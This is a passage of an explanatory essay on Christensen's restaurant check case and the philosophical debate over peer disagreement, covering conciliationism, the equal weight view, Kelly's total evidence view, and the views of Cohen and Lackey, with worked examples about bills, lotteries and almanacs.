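# Christensen's Restaurant Check Case and Conciliationism about Peer Disagreement

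## What is the restaurant check case, and why does Christensen think both friends should give ground?

The restaurant check case is a thought experiment in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Two equally skilled friends do the same sum in their heads at the end of a dinner and get different answers. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) used the case to argue that both friends should become much less confident in their answers when they learn that they disagree.

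Philosophers call the general problem peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone you have good reason to think is as well informed as you are on the question and as good at judging the evidence. Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement generally requires you to move your opinion toward hers. On a steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion, or at least stay closer to it than to hers. Christensen's dinner has become the standard example on the conciliationist side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) presents it as the central case for the strong form of the view, and Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, calls it canonical. Justin's paper defends conciliationism against one critic who had declared it dead and another who saw no hope for it.

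Most disagreements are easier to resolve than the restaurant case because the two people differ in their evidence or judgment, whereas the friends in the restaurant do not. In one of Christensen's examples, a friend thinks he may have had cereal this morning, but he vividly remembers bacon and eggs, which gives him evidence she lacks. In another, a friend is convinced that her son is the best violinist in his school, but parents are known to overrate their children. Christensen need not change his mind in either case. If a friend had more evidence or better judgment than he did, he clearly should move toward her view.

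### The dinner

Five people go out to eat. They can all see the total on the bill, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Christensen, who tells the story in the first person, and his friend each work out the shares in their heads. He becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, while she becomes just as confident that it is $45. Then they learn each other's answers.

Christensen gives no total, so suppose the bill is $179. The tip is $35.80, which makes $214.80, and a fifth of that is $42.96, or $43 in round dollars. One small slip can account for the whole disagreement. Someone who adds the 9 and the 5 and carries a 2 instead of a 1 will get $224.80, and a fifth of that is $44.96, or $45.

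The narrator could just as easily be the one who made the mistake. Had the bill been $187, the correct total would have been $224.40 and each share $44.88. If he had forgotten to carry the 1, he would have reached a total of $214.40 and a share of $42.88, which rounds to $43. At both dinners he arrives at $43 and notices nothing wrong.

Christensen then adds stipulations to the story to make the two friends peers. Each one rules out an explanation of their disagreement that would have favored one of them.

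| What Christensen stipulates | The explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the total and agrees on the tip and the even split | They started from different numbers, or meant different things by a "share" |
| The two have a long history of dividing checks in their heads | One of them is a novice, or an unknown quantity |
| They usually agree, and when they differ she is right as often as he is | One of them is simply the better calculator |
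| Neither is especially tired or energetic, or has had much more wine or coffee | One of them is off form tonight |
| Neither felt more or less confident than usual in this calculation | One of them had a warning sign that this sum had gone badly |

The record of past disagreements matters most. Two people can be equally accurate overall without being equally likely to be right when they disagree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I may think that Taylor is as likely as I am to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and still think it 95% likely that she would be the one in error if she denied it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, therefore counts someone as your peer when you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree. The friends at the restaurant meet that stricter test. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen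 gives a later version of the story, in which two diners round up to the nearest dollar and know they meet the test because they used a calculator whenever they differed in the past.

### Two verdicts

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Christensen thinks it "quite clear" that the narrator should lower his credence in $43 and raise his credence in $45. He also thinks the narrator should now give the two figures roughly equal credence, though he grants that this is "perhaps less obvious".

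Someone can accept the clear verdict without accepting the bolder one. If the narrator lowers his confidence in $43 from 0.95 to 0.6, he has taken his friend seriously but still thinks he is probably right. The bolder verdict belongs to the strong form of conciliationism, which Elga named the equal weight view. On this view, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

Giving the two answers equal credence does not have to mean giving each 0.5, since both friends may have made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students who often get different answers to their mathematics homework. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong 20% of the time. Based on that record, they should give each answer a credence of about 0.4 the next time they disagree. The friends at the restaurant should likewise become less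 confident in their own answers, but they should not compromise on $44, since neither has acquired any reason to believe that the share is that amount.

According to Christensen in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, even opponents of conciliationism typically concede that the narrator should end up at most slightly more confident in $43 than in $45. They dispute the reason for this verdict. The reason matters because it determines which other disagreements call for the same treatment.

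### Whose mistake was it?

The narrator could conclude that his friend has just had a bad night, since he seems to have new evidence against her, namely that she got the answer wrong. Richard Foley had argued similarly in 2001 that the opinions of people whose abilities we know little about deserve some trust by default, but lose it when they conflict with our own, because from our own point of view those people have become unreliable. Thomas Kelly, later one of Christensen's main critics, had extended this reasoning to acknowledged peers.

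Christensen agrees that her answer of $45 is evidence that she has made a mistake. But it is also evidence that he has, and so far nothing makes one more likely than the other.

Christensen offers an analogy, which he admits is crude. His watch, a year-old Acme that has always worked well, reads 4:10. His friend's watch, also a year-old Acme with a good record, reads 4:20. This gives him a new reason to suspect that her watch is fast and an equally good one to suspect that his own is slow. The fact that his watch is on his wrist makes no difference.

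The analogy is imperfect because a watch is not part of the person who wears it, whereas the narrator has to judge the dispute with the same mind that produced one of the answers. Perhaps that entitles him to give his own answer more weight than he would give his watch. To test this idea, Christensen needs an example described entirely from the first-person perspective, and he uses one about weather forecasting.

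Two meteorologists went to the same school, know the same models and study the same data. Their past forecasts have scored equally well. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% and the other at 45%. Applying the models takes judgment as well as calculation, so this case is more like real disagreements than the restaurant case is.

Suppose that before starting work they had asked each other who would be more likely to have made a mistake if their answers differed, perhaps even if he reached 55% and she reached 45%. Each should have answered, from their own point of view, that they would be equally likely to have erred. Now that they do disagree, he has his own reasoning vividly in mind and finds it persuasive, and he isn't persuaded by hers. But he knew all along that he would be in that position. When he said that they would be equally likely to err, he was already assuming that he would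 have a convincing-looking argument for his own figure, so having one can't be new evidence in his favor. Something he hadn't anticipated might be, such as noticing that she kept yawning as she went through the data.

This seems to me the best of Christensen's arguments, since it doesn't require anyone to view the dispute from a completely neutral standpoint. But it has a gap, because the forecaster knew beforehand only that he would have some persuasive reasoning, not what it would be or whether it would be any good. Kelly's objections start from this gap.

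The forecasting case also raises a worry that the restaurant case does not. A sum has one right answer, so at least one friend has made a mistake, whereas 55% and 45% might both be reasonable readings of the same data. In 2007 Christensen mostly assumed that a body of evidence supports a single best response, though he thought much of his case would survive without that assumption. He has since decided that the assumption doesn't matter. Speaking to Richard Marshall in *Disagreement*, he imagined an oracle who assures two forecasters that both of their predictions were perfectly rational. One forecaster still has reason to be less confident about tomorrow if the other's predictions have come true as often as his when they disagreed. On this later account, a peer's disagreement is a reason to doubt how reliable your thinking is, whether or not it is also a reason to doubt how rational you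 have been.

### The independence principle

From these examples Christensen draws two principles, both of which he calls rough. A person should assess the possible explanations of a disagreement in a way that is independent of his own reasoning on the disputed matter. And to the extent that this assessment makes his own error as good an explanation as the other person's, he should move his belief toward hers. The requirement of independent assessment is now known as the independence principle. Applied to the check, the argument goes like this:

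1. The two answers differ, so at least one of the friends has made a mistake.
2. If the narrator leaves his calculation out of it, everything he knows about the two of them (the record, the wine, how alert and how confident they were) counts equally for both.
3. So a slip of his explains the disagreement as well as a slip of hers.
4. So he should move his credence toward hers, and by the same steps she should move hers toward his.

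Someone who wants to resist the argument will usually challenge step 2, which requires the narrator to leave his own calculation out when he judges who is wrong. Suppose he instead reasons, "It's $43, so she's wrong." The inference is sound if the share is $43, but it begs the question, because it assumes what is in dispute. His only ground for $43 is the calculation that her answer has called into doubt, and he is using its result to certify that it went well. He would say the same thing if he had forgotten to carry the 1, and his friend can say "It's $45, so he's wrong" with as much right. As Christensen points out, a general policy of reasoning this way would let an amateur dismiss any number of people whom he himself regards as experts.

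The principle still lets him discount people when he has separate grounds for it. If a friend announces that she is the messiah, he can reasonably suspect a breakdown, because he knows something about what such beliefs usually indicate. The proud parent of the violinist is a milder case of the same kind. What he knows about delusions and about parents doesn't come from first settling whether this friend is the messiah or how well this child plays. At the restaurant he has nothing comparable to go on. (A friend who said $450 would be a different matter, and Christensen has to work to explain why.)

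A person can make the same mistake without anyone else involved. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes a pilot over Alaska who works out from the gauges that there is enough fuel to reach Sitka, then realizes that the plane is above 13,000 feet, where thin air is likely to impair reasoning. The pilot would be foolish to argue that the thin air has done no harm because the gauges show enough fuel and the pilot reached that conclusion. The gauge readings are first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether there is enough fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the pilot has judged the first-order evidence correctly. In the restaurant case, the printed total is first-order evidence, and the friend's answer of $45 acts as higher-order evidence about the narrator's arithmetic.

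While deciding whom to trust, the narrator has to set aside his reasoning from the total to $43, but he can still use facts about the total and about how people cope with totals like it. Suppose he knows that his friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and tonight's total has three 7s. Christensen argues that he should count this against her, even though he learned about the 7s by looking at the bill.

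Christensen told Marshall that he had tried to state this principle precisely but did not have a version he was happy with. It is relatively easy to apply in the restaurant case, because one short sum is easy to separate from everything else the narrator believes. If someone challenged nearly all of his beliefs, including his belief that he can think straight, he would have very little left with which to assess anyone.

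### Why halfway?

The two principles imply that the narrator should move toward his friend's view, but not how far. Elga argues that stopping short of halfway leads to absurdity. His example is two people judging horse races, but the argument also applies to restaurant bills. Suppose the narrator were right to be 70% confident in his own answer every time he and his friend disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, he would expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and he could be nearly certain that he had the better record. He would then have learned that he was better at arithmetic merely from the fact that they disagreed, without ever checking the answers with a calculator.

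Giving two opinions equal weight, however, is not the same as averaging them. Christensen describes a doctor who settles on a dosage with a credence of 0.97, then learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, has a credence of 0.96 in the same dosage. Averaging would lower his confidence slightly, but surely it should rise, since her work has confirmed his. Splitting the difference is meant for cases like the restaurant check, in which each opinion is evidence against the other.

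Christensen's own argument for those cases also concerns doctors. Two doctors who share a practice have examined the same gravely ill patient. Only two diagnoses, A and B, fit the symptoms, and they call for incompatible treatments. One doctor's credence is 65% in A and 35% in B, and his colleague's credences are the reverse. Suppose he knows from long experience that her reasoning tends to be slightly more reliable than his. Christensen says the doctor should treat for B, even though he feels persuaded only by his own reasoning, and asks any reader who hesitates to imagine being the patient.

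But treating for B makes sense only if the doctor now thinks B is the more likely diagnosis. His credence in B must have risen from 35% to over 50%, which is more than halfway to hers. So a colleague with a very slight edge deserves more than half the weight, and there seems little reason to deny that one with no edge deserves half.

The argument assumes that how far a person should move changes smoothly with the other person's reliability. Someone who favors his own opinion could reject that, but if he stopped at, say, 45% confidence in B when his colleague is exactly his equal, he would have to jump past 50% as soon as she became slightly better than he is. If that jump is as arbitrary as it looks, two equal doctors should both end up close to 50%, and the friends at the restaurant should be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

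## Should the friend who calculated correctly keep her answer?

Suppose the bill was $179, so the narrator's answer of $43 is correct and his friend made the mistake. She should change her answer, but it is less clear that he should become less confident in his, because the bill supports $43 as strongly after she announces $45 as it did before.

Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), argued that someone in this position may stand firm. If you have studied the evidence thoroughly and drawn the conclusion it supports, a peer's disagreement does not make it unreasonable to keep believing it. You only have to assume that you did better on this occasion, not that you are the better judge in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can decisively beat the other. Your peer can say the same about herself. Kelly answered that which of you is being reasonable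 typically depends on whose conclusion the evidence in fact supports.

Kelly also suspected that treating a peer's opinion as further evidence counts the same evidence twice. Insurers consider a driver's age because teenagers as a group are reckless, but an insurer who knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would learn nothing more from her age. Similarly, someone who already has all the evidence behind a peer's belief may have nothing left to learn from the belief itself. Kelly did not think this argument was decisive, and it looks weak in the restaurant case, because the friend's answer gives the narrator evidence about whether his arithmetic is right even though it adds no information about the bill.

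### Two students of Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both.

Kelly imagined a student who works through all the arguments about Newcomb's problem in a world like ours, where he supposed that opinion divides about evenly. He then imagined her in a world with the same arguments where, purely by accident, everyone who has studied the problem favors taking one box. He found it very doubtful that she should reach different conclusions in the two worlds. In the unanimous world, she can still see that there might have been peers who favored taking both boxes. If the case for taking both is strong,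 it should trouble her whether or not anyone accepts it. And if everyone agreed only because a tyrant had killed those who favored two boxes, their agreement would count for nothing.

Christensen replied with a version of the restaurant case. Suppose the narrator dismisses his friend's disagreement on the grounds that the only real question is which figure the numbers support. He could argue the same way if he were merely competent at mental arithmetic and dining with 17 expert mental calculators who had all reached $45. But it would then be grossly irrational for him to remain as confident as before, even if $43 was correct. This refutes the idea that disagreement never matters to the person who got the right answer, though it does not settle how much the disagreement of a single friend of equal ability should matter.

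In another of Christensen's examples, nobody disagrees. A doctor who is very reliable at working out dosages has just settled on one when she learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people err at such tasks. She has a duty to get the dosage checked before she gives the patient a prescription, because she can no longer be confident enough that it is right. This is true even if she is in the other 1% and has made no mistake.

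The doctor has always known that she could make mistakes, but now she has evidence that she probably has made one. Christensen likewise distinguishes possible disagreement, which shows only that you are fallible, from actual disagreement, which makes it more likely that you have erred this time. Imagining what a rational peer would think doesn't give you the same information, because if you have misjudged the arguments, you will probably misjudge her response to them too. So the student in the divided world should be less confident in taking one box than the student in the unanimous one. The tyrant case does not change this conclusion, because killing dissenters produces agreement that has nothing to do with how people judged the arguments.

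Christensen admits that his position is somewhat odd. A perfectly rational thinker who was certain of her own perfection would have no reason to defer to anyone, but he thinks rationality can require an imperfect thinker to abandon the answer that the original evidence supports. He accepts this because nobody at the table can reasonably be certain of having reasoned perfectly.

### The rejected proof

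Kelly moved some way toward Christensen in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010). He described a mathematician who, working alone, finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and rightly becomes almost certain that the conjecture is true. She then shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, taking care that they don't influence each other, and each declares it unsound. Kelly now held that she should become less confident, because her colleagues' verdicts are evidence even though they are misleading.

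Even the first colleague's verdict must make some difference to the mathematician's confidence. If she could ignore it completely, she would be just as confident when she went to the second colleague and could ignore him for the same reason, and so on through the whole profession.

In Kelly's view, a proof that she has correctly recognized as a proof is very strong evidence, and one person's failure to appreciate it does not cancel it. He therefore did not conclude that she should give her colleague's judgment the same weight as her own. According to his new position, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the first-order and the higher-order evidence.

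Kelly's main case against the equal weight view concerns two peers whom Christensen later named Right and Wrong. They have the same evidence for a hypothesis. Right has a credence of 0.2, which is what the evidence supports, and Wrong has a credence of 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly objects that they would end up there whatever the evidence had supported. That would make sense for a stranger who knew only their two opinions, but Right and Wrong still have the evidence. He thinks the two opinions should move them toward the middle but the original evidence should still count, so the reasonable credence is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. He gives no formula for finding it because he thinks how much the opinions and the original evidence each count varies from case to case.

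The argument for a figure below 0.5 depends on treating the opinions of Right and Wrong as equally strong and opposed. Christensen thinks an onlooker should treat them that way, but Right should not. The narrator does not become any surer of $43 by reflecting that he got $43, though he would become surer if his friend had got it too. His own answer cannot serve as a check on itself. Similarly, Wrong's opinion is the only one that provides a check for Right, and it counts against her.

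Christensen also describes a museum visitor who sees what looks like a red canvas. A sign explains that half the canvases in the show are red and half are white but lit to look red. The sign favors neither color, but after reading it the visitor should have a credence of only 0.5 that the canvas is red. So evidence that is balanced in itself can cancel other evidence completely. The example does not show whether a peer's disagreement weakens the original evidence as much as the sign does.

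### Can two bad judgments make a good one?

Kelly's other main objection, which he owes to Aaron Bronfman, concerns peers who both get the evidence wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer has a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. They meet, follow the equal weight view and settle on 0.8. Kelly imagines that they tell each other their reasons and find that they have the same inadequate ones. Neither had a reasonable belief before the meeting, but the equal weight view seems to imply that both have one afterward. This is called bootstrapping, because the peers appear to pull themselves up to a reasonable belief without any good support for it.

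He thinks the problem also arises for someone thinking alone. If averaging the opinions of two, three or four peers settles what they should believe, it is hard to see why the same rule should not apply to one person. The average of one opinion is that opinion, so any credence a competent person formed would automatically be reasonable.

Christensen agrees that the two peers' credence of 0.8 is not reasonable, but denies that conciliationism implies otherwise. He regards conciliationism as a view about how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's opinion. People can respond correctly to that opinion and still hold an unreasonable belief because they misjudged the original evidence, which still counts against them.

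Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, finds this answer incomplete. He compares the mistaken peers to someone who believes, because of a Ouija board, that London is in France, and then learns that Obama is in London. It would be inconsistent for him to keep both beliefs and deny that Obama is in France, but he should give up his belief about London rather than conclude that Obama is in France. Similarly, it may be incoherent for a mistaken peer to ignore a disagreement, but that does not establish what she ought to believe instead. The total evidence view does have an answer, which is that she should believe whatever all her evidence supports.

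Cohen considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is that conciliationists could restrict the equal weight view to people who have read the evidence correctly. Right would then move from 0.2 to 0.5, while Wrong should move all the way to 0.2, which both the original evidence and Right's opinion support. Wrong would end up closer than Right to what the original evidence supports. Cohen accepts this odd result because the disagreement gave Right misleading evidence and Wrong good evidence.

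Cohen also tentatively suggests that Wrong's good record gives Wrong some reason to trust his own credence as well as Right's, so 0.5 could be reasonable for both of them. To avoid making every belief of a competent person reasonable, he adds that an obvious blunder cancels this support but a subtle one does not. That helps with difficult philosophical arguments, but it is less clear how it applies to a mistake in carrying a digit, which is easy to miss until someone points it out.

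### Recognizing what the evidence supports

The friend who calculated correctly may still seem unable to use her advantage. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, and nobody could tell which was working, it would be unreasonable to favor the first just because it happened to be working. Kelly accepts this, but points out that peers can compare their reasons, whereas we can't see how a thermometer produced its reading. He also denies that peers are equally bad at telling whose reasons are good. In his view, someone who recognizes what the evidence supports knows that the evidence supports it, so she is better justified in thinking she got it right than someone who only thinks she did.

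The friend who calculated correctly does not need separate evidence that she has read the evidence correctly. For example, you can see that everything you now know supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. You can't be relying on further evidence to see this, because everything you now know already includes all your evidence. According to Kelly, a person who reasons badly may feel as certain as one who reasons well, but it does not follow that they are equally justified.

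Cohen doubts that this advantage survives the disagreement. If recognizing something requires knowing it, then Right may have recognized what the evidence supported before she met Wrong, but presumably she no longer knows it once a peer has contradicted her. If she still did, it would be hard to explain why she couldn't ignore him altogether. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement might destroy her knowledge, but he does not think it would put her in the same position as Wrong.

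Cohen argues that even if Right remains better justified than Wrong, she cannot favor her own answer for that reason alone. I may have better grounds for trusting my thermometer than you have for trusting yours, and still have no idea how well yours works. To favor my reading, I need reason to think my thermometer is working better. Similarly, Right needs reason to think her response is better than Wrong's. If she relies on her own judgment about that, Wrong can rely on his and reach the opposite verdict.

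Cohen also tries to derive a contradiction from Kelly's position. They agree that how you should revise a belief depends only on what your evidence supports. Cohen thinks Right should split the difference if Wrong's credence is also a reasonable reading of the evidence, and Kelly thinks she should not if it is unreasonable. But Cohen says she cannot tell from her evidence which it is, so her response would have to depend on something outside her evidence. Kelly can resist this argument because he thinks that peers can sometimes both keep their credences when they know that both are reasonable, and that Right's evidence does bear on whether Wrong has misread it. The argument therefore does not settle whether Right can still recognize what her evidence supports after Wrong has disagreed. Cohen's point about lost knowledge is the stronger challenge, because it starts from Kelly's own account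 of recognition.

### Keeping score without a calculator

Elga meant his argument about the hundred disagreements to rule out views like Kelly's too, because he thought the argument applied even if you had in fact judged much better than your friend.

Kelly replies that the argument assumes a fixed policy, such as being 70% confident that the friend is wrong whenever the two of you disagree. He rejects every such policy. On the total evidence view, you should sometimes favor your own answer and sometimes your friend's, depending on the evidence in each case. If you really have assessed the evidence better in most of a long series of disagreements, he sees nothing absurd in gradually concluding that you are the better judge. His example is a seminar in which another student seems sensible at the first meeting but then defends one view after another with flimsy arguments and weak replies. Kelly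 thinks you could learn from this that the student isn't your peer, provided his arguments really are as weak as you think.

In the seminar, however, you hear the other student's reasons as well as his verdicts, and you watch him answer objections, so Kelly's reply seems right about that case. Elga's argument seems right about two friends who only ever compare answers to sums, because they have no such evidence.

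Christensen argues that a conciliationist can also stop trusting the student without relying on any of the disputed arguments. He imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are only 1% accurate. You are extremely sure that yours is a good one, and a stranger's disagrees with it. Suppose the entries are all yes-or-no claims, the almanacs err independently, and you are certain that yours is good. Your confidence in the first disputed entry should then fall from 98% to about 60%. If the almanacs disagree about a second entry, it should climb back to about 93%, and after a third disagreement to more than 99%. Two good almanacs would hardly ever disagree three times in a row, so the stranger's is almost certainly bad. You can likewise lose trust in a student who disagrees with you about everything, if you had better reason beforehand to rule out that you were hopeless at the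 subject than to rule out that he was.

### The bill on the table

The restaurant case is awkward for Kelly. The total, the tip and the number of diners together entail the correct share, which is the strongest support evidence can give an answer. If reading the evidence correctly gives a peer an advantage, the narrator's advantage should be enormous. Yet most opponents of conciliationism accept something close to Christensen's verdict.

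Kelly comes closest to the problem with an example in which two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out. One gets 5,863 and the other 5,883. He thinks they should split the difference, because neither remembers the individual numbers and all they have left are two conflicting totals from people who are equally good at arithmetic. But the friends at the restaurant can still see the bill, so this explanation does not apply to them as it stands. Kelly says it is "far from clear" how to think about mathematical evidence in cases of calculation.

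He could allow the narrator to stand firm. The case of the 17 experts would not refute this position, since he thinks that enough independent opinions can outweigh almost any first-order evidence. But he would have to reject a very widely shared judgment about the original case. He would also have to say that the narrator may stand firm when the bill is $179 but not when it is $187 and the narrator has forgotten to carry the 1, even though the two dinners seem exactly alike to the narrator.

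A better answer for Kelly would build on his account of recognition. Someone who does a sum in his head usually remembers the result but not the steps. The narrator can see the bill, but he can't simply see that it supports $43. He mostly remembers that he got $43, so he is in much the same position as someone reading a thermometer. The mathematician, by contrast, can go back through her proof line by line. On this account, the narrator should be less confident now, but can regain his confidence by working through the sum on paper.

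That would give Kelly the usual verdict, but it would also bring him closer to Christensen. The narrator's advantage would depend on how securely he has grasped the bill's support for his answer, as well as on how strong that support is. A conciliationist can accept much of this, because the narrator can know, without relying on the answer he got, that a quick mental sum is less reliable than careful written work. The two sides would then disagree mainly about peers who have both worked carefully through the same reasoning and still reach different conclusions, which happens often in philosophy but hardly ever with a restaurant bill.

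## Why may you dismiss a friend who says $450?

Christensen also imagines an extreme case in which the friend becomes confident that each person owes $450 rather than $45. The bill is $179, so $450 is more than twice what the whole table has to pay, including the tip. Christensen thinks the narrator need not significantly lower his confidence in $43 or raise his very low confidence in $450. The word "significantly" leaves room for a tiny adjustment, because someone may have quietly ordered a very expensive bottle of wine and the narrator may also have misread the total.

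Hardly anyone disputes this verdict. As Worsnip observes in *Disagreement about Disagreement?* (2014), almost everyone on both sides of the debate accepts that some disagreements with a supposed peer call for little or no change of mind. But conciliationists have trouble explaining why this is one of them. The narrator would naturally say his friend is wrong because a share can't be more than the whole bill. That is also his reason for rejecting $450, and under the independence principle he must set such reasoning aside while he judges who made the mistake. If he may say "It can't be $450, so she's wrong," it is hard to see why he may not say "It's $43, so she's wrong" when she answers $45.

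### Why confidence is not enough

Christensen rejects the explanation that the narrator may dismiss his friend simply because he is so sure that the share is not $450. In the ordinary case, the narrator may be very sure of $43 because he has been right 99% of the time, but if his friend has the same record, his confidence gives him almost no reason to think that she made the mistake.

A lottery example shows this more clearly. The lottery has a million tickets, and each carries three six-digit numbers whose sum is the number entered in the draw. The friend has one ticket, so the narrator can be 99.9999% confident that it lost. He adds its numbers in his head, looks up the winning number in the newspaper and finds that they don't match. Then the friend does the same and announces that she has won. As long as he can rule out a joke, his confidence that the ticket lost should fall far below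 the initial 99.9999%.

Suppose each of them gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of the million numbers. If the ticket won, he must have made a mistake, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred. If it lost, she must have made a mistake that happened to produce the winning number, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million. The second chance is a million times smaller than the first, which cancels the million-to-one odds against her ticket. He should now think it about as likely as not that she has won.

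### A check that students learn in school

Christensen attributes the difference between the lottery and the extreme case to the kind of reasoning each person used. In the lottery, both friends relied on the same odds and one mental addition each, so neither was more likely to have made a mistake. To reject $450 at the restaurant, the narrator relies on both his calculation of $43 and a check that middle-school students learn for catching mistakes, which is to ask whether an answer makes sense. This check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. He has no reason to think his friend did this check and good reason to doubt it.

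If the narrator had come up with $450 himself and then compared it with the bill, he would have thrown it out at once, so he trusts this comparison no matter whose calculation it rules out. He is relying on the fact that his reasoning was of a very reliable kind, and Christensen thinks the independence principle allows this. Similarly, if a child who is just learning arithmetic says $45 at dinner, the narrator might say "It's $43, so she's wrong," but his real reason for dismissing her answer is what he knows about the abilities of children and adults.

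A critic could suspect that the narrator dismisses $450 simply because it strikes him as absurd, and that the appeal to reliable kinds of reasoning only hides this. Christensen replies with a case of two friends who can tell with extreme accuracy whether an eight-digit number is prime. They just "see" the answer without calculating, though each very occasionally sees wrongly. One seems to see that a number is prime, and the other that it isn't. If neither is joking, drunk or tired, each should become less confident, even though the answer still seems as clear to each as before.

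So an answer can seem obvious to someone without giving him reason to blame the person who rejects it. The parallel with the restaurant is imperfect, though, because the friends know their gift sometimes fails, while it is hard to imagine how anyone could wrongly "see" that one share can't exceed the whole bill. Christensen admits he can't find a natural way to give the friend who says $450 an equally trustworthy kind of reasoning.

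The check excludes $450, but it supports $43 no more than it supports $45. The narrator can keep his confidence in $43 only because his friend's answer, once dismissed, gives him no evidence about his own calculation. But it might give him some, since $450 is $45 with the decimal point in the wrong place. If he suspects that she misplaced it, he has some reason to treat her answer as $45 and is partly back in the ordinary case. He would have no such reason if she had said $612.

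### Evidence in plain view

Kelly's total evidence view offers a more direct explanation. He holds that very substantial first-order evidence tends to swamp a peer's opinion, though a peer's opinion can swamp thin first-order evidence. On this view, the bill in the extreme case is such strong evidence against $450 that one friend's opinion can make almost no difference.

The strength of the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the bill rules out $45 as conclusively as it rules out $450. The narrator can see at a glance that the share is not $450, but he has to do a sum to discover that it is not $45. If Kelly relies on this difference, he can also accept Christensen's verdict about the lottery, because although the ticket and the newspaper together settle whether the friend won, neither the narrator nor the friend can see the answer without adding.

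If enough equally reliable people independently said $450, Kelly would expect their agreement to outweigh what the narrator thinks he sees on the bill. Christensen would first ask whether any of them had checked the answer against the total. Kelly gives no formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence, so his view is consistent with the verdict on the extreme case but only weakly predicts it.

### Confidence and personal information

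Jennifer Lackey's explanation gives high confidence a larger role, but combines it with what people know about themselves. In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008), she used "nonconformists" for roughly the steadfast side of the debate and "conformists" for the conciliationist side. She thinks both sides wrongly treat disagreement as having the same force in every case, and she developed an alternative in a longer paper of the same title (2010) and in *What should we do when we disagree?* (2010).

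Lackey begins the second of these papers with two colleagues who have argued about the existence of God for ten years. They are equally able, know the same arguments and have told each other all their reasons, but they still disagree. Nonconformists face what she calls the "one against many" problem. They have to explain why the dissent of many independent peers eventually requires a change of mind if the dissent of one peer requires none. Conformists face the "many against one" problem, since they seem to give a single dissenter too much influence when many other peers agree with you.

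These problems don't affect every view of either kind. Kelly's mathematician, whose colleagues rejected her sound proof one after another, already had to lose some confidence after the first rejection. A conciliationist who works with credences can count every opinion, so one dissenter among twenty peers has little effect.

On Lackey's own justificationist view, how much you should revise your belief in a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you had in it and on your personal information, meaning what you know about your own condition and don't know equally well about your peer's. For example, you may know that you are not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from a medicine, without knowing the same about her. If you were highly and justifiably confident, this information breaks the symmetry between you. You can conclude that something is probably wrong with her,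 stop treating her as a peer on this question and keep your belief. If you were less confident, the symmetry remains and you have to revise, as the friends must when their answers are $43 and $45.

Besong discusses two of Lackey's examples in *Disagreeing with Confidence*. In one, Lackey has lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eats at My Thai, a restaurant on Michigan Avenue. Her neighbor Jack moved in the same weekend she did and also knows the city well. If Jack denies that My Thai is on Michigan Avenue, she may go on believing that it is. In the other, she is reading in a library with her friend Eva when she glimpses a bird and hastily concludes that it was a magpie. Eva, who was looking out of the same window, says that nothing flew by. Lackey can't be highly confident that she saw a magpie or even a bird, but she can be highly confident that she saw something, and Eva's denial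 doesn't require her to give up that belief.

The extreme case fits this pattern. The narrator is justifiably certain, or nearly so, that his share is not larger than the bill, and he knows more about his own state than about his friend's. Lackey also allows for "protected" beliefs, which are weaker beliefs that a strongly justified one shields from disagreement. That would explain why the narrator can also keep his belief that the share is $43. His confidence in that figure rests on one quick sum, but his certainty that $450 is too much lets him discount the friend who disputes $43.

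Worsnip objects that how confident someone is in a claim doesn't determine how much a disagreement should change his confidence. Someone may be very confident partly because he expects nobody to dispute the claim, and then an unexpected dissenter should greatly reduce his confidence. Worsnip thinks it matters more how firmly you can estimate each person's reliability. If a stranger at a conference tells you that disguised lizards run the world's governments, you can easily lower your estimate of his reliability because you knew so little about him.

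He illustrates this with an example adapted from Roger White. You know that you are right 90% of the time, and a stranger is equally likely to be right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. You would disagree with the least reliable stranger 22% of the time and the most reliable 14% of the time, so a disagreement suggests that the stranger is less reliable. But it lowers your estimate of the stranger's reliability only from 90% to a little over 89%. The narrator's friend is not a stranger. After many dinners, the narrator knows his friend's record about as well as his own, and he may still dismiss $450.

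### Tom Grabit and his twin

On the most natural reading of Lackey, high justified confidence and an advantage in personal information are always enough to let you stand firm. Besong thinks this makes people too dogmatic, and adapts an example from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson to show why. Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat. He is sure that the man is Tom Grabit, a student he has often seen in class, and when he calls out Tom's name, the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence says that Tom wasn't in the library. Tom had told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that he has an identical twin, John. For all Terence knows, John was in the library.

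Keith should surely become less confident. But he was highly and justifiably confident before Terence spoke, and he knows more about his own mental state than about Terence's. If those two conditions are always enough to justify dismissing a disagreement, he may decide that something is wrong with Terence and stay just as confident.

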